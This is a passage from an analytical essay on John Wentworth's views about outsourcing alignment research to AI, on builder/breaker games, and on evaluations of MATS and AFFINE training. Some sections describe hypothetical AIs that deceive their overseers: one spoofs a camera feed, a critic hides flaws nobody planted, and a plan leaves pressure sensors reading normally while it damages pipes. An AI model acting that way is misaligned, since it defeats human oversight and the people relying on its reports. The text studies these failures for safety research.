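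A better interface might prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. Putting a small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But the designers had to know which mistake the pilots were making. Similarly, a good interface for alignment research needs a designer who already understands alignment. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand the work to an AI to learn as much as possible about aligning systems smarter than people, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

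A reviewer of the post replied that checking an idea is usually easier than producing it. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 × 97 works. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false of ideas, a person who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. This is a good argument against the claim that clients gain nothing from experts. It is weaker when the client needs to know that a plan has no serious flaw, because the client must then search for flaws, which may be as hard as making the plan. The reviewer also worried that a reckless company would ask its own AI for advice and receive a reckless plan. The reviewer thought outsourcing might work only with small steps, long reflection and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

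Other commenters objected that if people are too ignorant to recognize a good solution from an AI, they are also too ignorant to recognize one of their own. Wentworth agreed that this is true at any given moment, but said that people can gain expertise, which also makes them better at using an AI. One commenter then suggested that people could delegate the search for ways to check the work, and then check those methods themselves. Wentworth answered that the client in the video needs to stop inventing cleverer plans and draw some lines on paper.

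Wentworth's answer works against people who want to avoid studying alignment, but many supporters of automation aren't trying to avoid it. One commenter wanted to do alignment research now partly to automate it well later, and thought that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they could probably succeed with many AI systems at about human level. Shah, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. He wants to hire people more competent than himself, while guarding against work that looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI but doesn't change his general approach. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the work a well-informed client can evaluate.

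### Work with and without a reliable check

Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) separates research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. People can judge conceptual research, which includes describing new dangers and evaluating overall strategies, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy and forecasting often persist for a very long time.

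He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on human oversight or study what happens inside models. His immediate goal is a modest one, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people have more hope of judging its work than a superintelligence's. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Wentworth is much less likely to accept this, because an experiment usually starts with somebody deciding what to look for, and he expects that people won't know what to look for.

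Mathematics shows how much a reliable check can help. If thousands of AI agents look for a proof of a famous conjecture, a computer can check every step of each attempt and reject any false step, however persuasive. In the model of the tree, *s* is then close to zero for bad proofs. The mathematicians who posed the problem have also done much of the client's job by stating precisely what would count as a solution. The agents don't need to divide the problem into small pieces. They can try separate approaches until one works, which takes much less coordination. A success like this would fit Wentworth's greater optimism about mathematics, but would be only weak evidence that a large group could divide up a problem in alignment.

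Experimental research has a less complete check. Even if an AI designs experiments well, somebody still has to choose the questions and decide what counts as success, and Wentworth expects an ignorant client to get those decisions wrong. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on judging such research, because the same difficulty slows the automation of biology and AI development. But he warns that their solutions might come too late to help with alignment if AI systems are already improving very fast by then.

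Wei Dai has pointed out that even an AI that honestly tries to help may not be good enough at the most difficult alignment problems, and may produce wrong answers that look right both to people and to itself. People may notice fairly easily when an AI isn't trying, because it will cut corners on simple tasks too.

By the end of 2025, Wentworth had accepted a larger role for AI. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that if very powerful AI arrives soon, people will have to hand over some of the research. He still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because people need to tell real progress from "slop", and he plans to keep working on the foundations until very late. Readers' assessments of his own theory of natural abstractions show how hard it can be to judge progress. One reader thought the theory was a small advance on a few toy cases, comparable to thousands of earlier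 contributions to the study of concepts. Another doubted that the mathematics was much progress towards solving alignment, but ranked Wentworth's work as a whole third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

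## How can newcomers get past their first ideas, and is the advice sound?

Wentworth calls the progress from a first idea to work on something plausibly useful the Path of Alignment Maturity. He guesses that it takes most newcomers about five years, based on what he says is very limited data. Alignment was a small field in 2022, so he can't have watched many people complete it. The figure also leaves out anyone who gave up.

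### What he thinks speeds people up

Wentworth thinks people progress much faster if they look for problems in their own plans, alone or in a group whose members argue with each other. This is hard for someone who is attached to a plan, especially if it is their only one. He therefore advises newcomers to find a second or third approach, so they have something to move on to if the first one fails.

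Knowledge from outside alignment also helps. Wentworth has noticed that philosophers tend to progress unusually quickly. He expects people who have founded and worked at a few startups to progress faster than people who have worked only at one big company, and both to progress faster than people who have never left academia. He spent about five years on problems related to agency before turning to alignment, and estimates that this later saved him three or four years. By those figures, the earlier work took more time than it saved, and he doesn't recommend it for speed alone.

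Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, added that established researchers from other fields might start with bad ideas distinctive to their fields, so a psychologist might go wrong differently from an economist or a moral philosopher. Newcomers with such backgrounds may therefore sometimes make an uncommon mistake instead of a common one. That would still be useful to a funder who wants projects that don't all fail together.

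Wentworth expects slower progress from people who spend their time on the technical details of one approach and rarely ask whether it is the right one. In 2022 he guessed that this problem was worse at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, than at DeepMind and Conjecture, where he understood that researchers held more varied views. But somebody has to work on the details to find out whether an approach can succeed. If the common first ideas are whole research topics, as Hubinger argued, a newcomer who changes topic at every objection may never learn enough about any of them to judge it.

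### Builder and breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) offer one way to look for problems. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI might find a plan that keeps a perfect picture of the diamond on the screen after a thief has taken the real one. The researchers want to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond, even when the camera shows something else.

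They search for a training method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a method.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder explains what the AI should learn in that situation.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the AI could learn instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible. If this succeeds, the breaker has to find another story, and if it fails, the builder has to find another method.

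Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail, however unlikely, because they want one that keeps working as AI systems become more capable.

The Alignment Game Tree, which Wentworth uses in his training, records such exchanges as a branching list. In one completed tree, the players propose an AI that has five minutes and limited resources for each task. The breaker objects that the AI could delegate the task to another AI with its own five minutes, and so on. The builder answers that the AI should genuinely value finishing within five minutes. The breaker replies that defining this rigorously is as hard as aligning the AI.

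*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends the game as a substitute for trying things and seeing them fail, which is how scientists usually develop judgement. Newcomers can't do that with the AI systems that worry alignment researchers, because those systems don't exist yet. A commenter there suggests that stuck breakers ask how a clever human would get around the plan. If that doesn't help, they can imagine that the human thinks ten times as fast and can make ten copies of themselves.

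### A worked round

A common first idea is to train an AI to point out flaws in another AI's plan. In an invented round of the game, one AI plans changes to a city's water supply. The builder proposes a second AI, the critic, which earns a reward whenever engineers agree that it has found a flaw. The breaker answers that this rewards criticism engineers find convincing. The critic may learn to raise faults they already understand and leave out a serious one that they would dismiss.

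The builder repairs the method by having engineers plant flaws in sound plans. The critic now earns one point for finding the planted flaw and loses one for reporting anything else, so persuasion no longer helps. The breaker then describes two critics, one that reports every flaw it detects and one that reports only flaws an engineer might have planted. If one plan in 20 also contains a real flaw that the engineers missed, the first critic loses a point for reporting it and averages 0.95 points per plan, while the second averages 1. Training therefore slightly favours the critic that does not report dangers no engineer has thought of.

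The builder's second repair replaces the engineers' judgement with test results. Engineers carry out the plans at test sites, instruments record what goes wrong, and the critic earns points for predicting what the instruments record. This rewards the critic for finding faults that no engineer understands. But the breaker can now describe a plan that damages the pipes and makes the pressure sensors read normally. A critic that predicts the damage scores worse than one that predicts the readings. The builder can add more sensors, but someone has to decide what they measure, and nobody can test a plan whose failure would destroy the city.

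Each repair makes the critic better at finding some flaws, but in every version people must recognize a flaw, directly or with instruments, before they can reward the critic for reporting it. A newcomer who notices this can stop adding similar repairs and look for a method that doesn't depend on recognizing the flaw.

### A plan aimed at the hard part

Wentworth thinks many proposals have this defect. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he compares them to a shell game, in which the hard part moves from one black box to another but never goes away. He contrasts them with his own proposal to retarget an AI's search process. Researchers would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, to correct a badly aimed search before it became dangerous.

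If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, that an AI trained towards one goal may come to pursue another. People would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth expects disaster if they aim a superintelligence at slightly the wrong one. He still considers eliminating inner alignment real progress because the remaining problem is simpler than the original. He also guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in the AI's own concepts than "human values".

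The proposal assumes excellent interpretability tools. This may hide some of the difficulty, because researchers would have to check that a concept they found inside the AI was the one they meant.

Shah mainly doubted that an AI would plan with a general search process. An AI that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, and most of its skill would lie in the part that produced those ten. If training has shaped that part to serve the old goal, changing how the AI chooses among the ten may not help much. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Someone could tell it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its shortcuts for judging who is winning would no longer be useful.

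Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination, not just the exit. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. One acquaintance's job had included calming neighbours after a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah eventually accepted that an AI could work roughly as Wentworth described, but he still expected real systems to depend more on habits specific to their training. If Shah is right, the proposal removes the hard part only for a kind of AI that people may never build.

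### Do people give up on ideas too soon?

The commenter moridinamael worried that researchers reject ideas because nobody can guarantee success. The commenter suggested that perhaps no idea comes with a guarantee, and that the field will end up with undeveloped ideas, each abandoned after somebody found a way it might fail. Wentworth answered that a breaker's example usually represents a class of failures, and that newcomers often object that the particular failure is unlikely without asking how many similar ones there are. He added that people tend to say nobody knows whether an idea will work even when similar situations, such as clients hiring experts, provide plenty of evidence.

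Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thought it was very difficult to reason correctly without formal experiments. He said that alignment researchers dismiss potentially useful ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. For example, he said nobody had clearly explained why rewarding an AI for making him smile must fail, although he thought the idea was terrible and would probably fail. Wentworth replied that the field is too young for anyone to prove such things either way, so most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work. This is sensible if their estimates are good, but Pope questioned them. A small experiment may be worth running even on an unpromising idea, because a surprising result could redirect years of work.

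In a discussion of Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a commenter made a similar complaint about the builder/breaker game, objecting that it leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, if a developer rewards an AI for approaching diamonds, a breaker will say that the AI might come to care about the reward itself. The commenter wanted researchers to find out when an AI comes to care about the reward and when it comes to care about diamonds before they gave up on ordinary training.

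Demski, who works on the theory of agency, replied that the builder can make that argument. In his version the two players cooperate, the builder may claim that a plan will probably work, and they can return to a rejected plan if the alternatives look worse. He suspected that the bias lay in how he applied the game, not in the game itself. In the invented round, the builder could propose an experiment that trains a critic on planted flaws and then checks whether it also reports flaws that nobody planted. A good result wouldn't rule out failure in a more capable critic, but it would be a reason to keep working on the idea.

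### The summer of 2022

Wentworth used this approach with about a dozen people at MATS in 2022. They built game trees and worked in teams that argued about each other's ideas. He encouraged them to change problems and strategies, and most did so several times. They also spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", in which he gave them intensive feedback so that they could learn to predict his reaction to a plan. On a third day they did the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth found these exercises relatively demanding and doubts that most groups should copy them, but he expects most of the other activities to work with many more people.

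Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective" impression was that MATS saved the median participant about three years. Their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. This would be a remarkable result for one summer, but he had no comparison group, and since MATS selects its participants, some of them might have progressed quickly anywhere. He also did not measure outcomes, for example by scoring each person's ideas before and after the programme.

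There was also no independent judge of the participants' ideas. The participants had spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would criticize, so their ideas would probably have sounded better to him afterwards even if they were no more likely to work. He has suggested counting how often people change projects as a rough sign of progress, but warned that the count would become useless if people aimed for it. His own participants already had a reason to change projects because he was encouraging them to.

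Radford Neal, another commenter, worried that mentors might pass on their mistakes. If a mentor rejects an idea for a wrong reason, the field needs a newcomer who notices. Neal thought people would find it easier to question an argument in a paper than one from their own mentor. GeneSmith added that the most talented newcomers would compete for places in such a programme, leaving fewer capable people to find the error independently.

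Wentworth answered that he gives participants very little feedback on their ideas outside the shoulder exercises, because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He wants them to practise with peers and learn to find the holes in their plans themselves. This answer satisfied GeneSmith. The approach reduces the risk of deference, but a group of newcomers who have read the same essays can still share a mistake.

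Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought that too many people had already learned to imagine Yudkowsky's advice, and that this pushed them to think in a crude version of his concepts. Wentworth said he had chosen the image of an adviser on the shoulder to keep his views separate from the participants' own. When he disagreed with participants, they sometimes answered that their "John model" had said the same. He acknowledged that this was only indirect evidence that they kept the views separate. A person can reject an adviser's verdict and still describe the problem in the adviser's terms, which is what worried Kulveit.

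### Later training programmes

The AFFINE seminar, which ran near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, followed some of the same principles. In their announcement, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, its organisers said they wanted promising newcomers to understand large pieces of the problem deeply. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) describes how thirty participants did much of the teaching, using an app to offer explanations of topics they knew. The organisers thought that good mentors were scarce and that relying on them discouraged initiative. They also found it hard to free people from the pressure to produce something. Participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

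A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. This suggests that their views changed a great deal, but it doesn't show whether their views improved. The organisers say they can't measure their main aim, getting people to think freely about the whole problem. The seminar also provides little evidence about builder/breaker, since the organisers list workshops on it among their plans for future events. AFFINE intends to study Wentworth's MATS training and has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027.

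In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, participants estimated that their research taste, meaning their judgement about which research is worth doing, had improved by 1.35 points out of 10. They also reported gains of 1.25 points in explaining how their work would help and 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge. Research taste is close to what Wentworth hopes to teach, but people with poor research taste may also misjudge how much it has improved.

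Mentors' ratings have a different weakness. In an analysis of several later cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' scores. A mentor impressed by someone's technical work may also rate their judgement highly, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether that person has outgrown a bad first idea.

Surveys of former participants mostly concern careers. Richards reported in 2024 that 78% of 72 respondents from the first four programmes, including the one in summer 2022, were working on alignment or on keeping AI systems under control. Only 46% of those invited answered. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni by MATS, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with professional connections. Someone can gain all of these benefits while still working on their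 first idea. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

None of these surveys had a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes MATS as one of the most transparent programmes it examined, but says the MATS survey combined alumni who thought the programme had "possibly" made a difference with those who thought it "probably" had. Chris Clay, who collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, asked in January 2024 for somebody to estimate how many people would have entered the field anyway, but apparently nobody has. Ryan Kidd of MATS agrees that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one, and says that many rejected applicants are very capable.

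MATS made about 120 offers to those roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and waitlisted another 63. A year later, independent researchers could compare project proposals from accepted and waitlisted people without knowing who had attended. To test Wentworth's advice itself, a programme could randomly assign some participants to builder/breaker sessions and give the others the same time for ordinary research. The researchers judging the results would need to include people who disagree with Wentworth about the hard part, or the study might measure only how well participants had learned his view of it.
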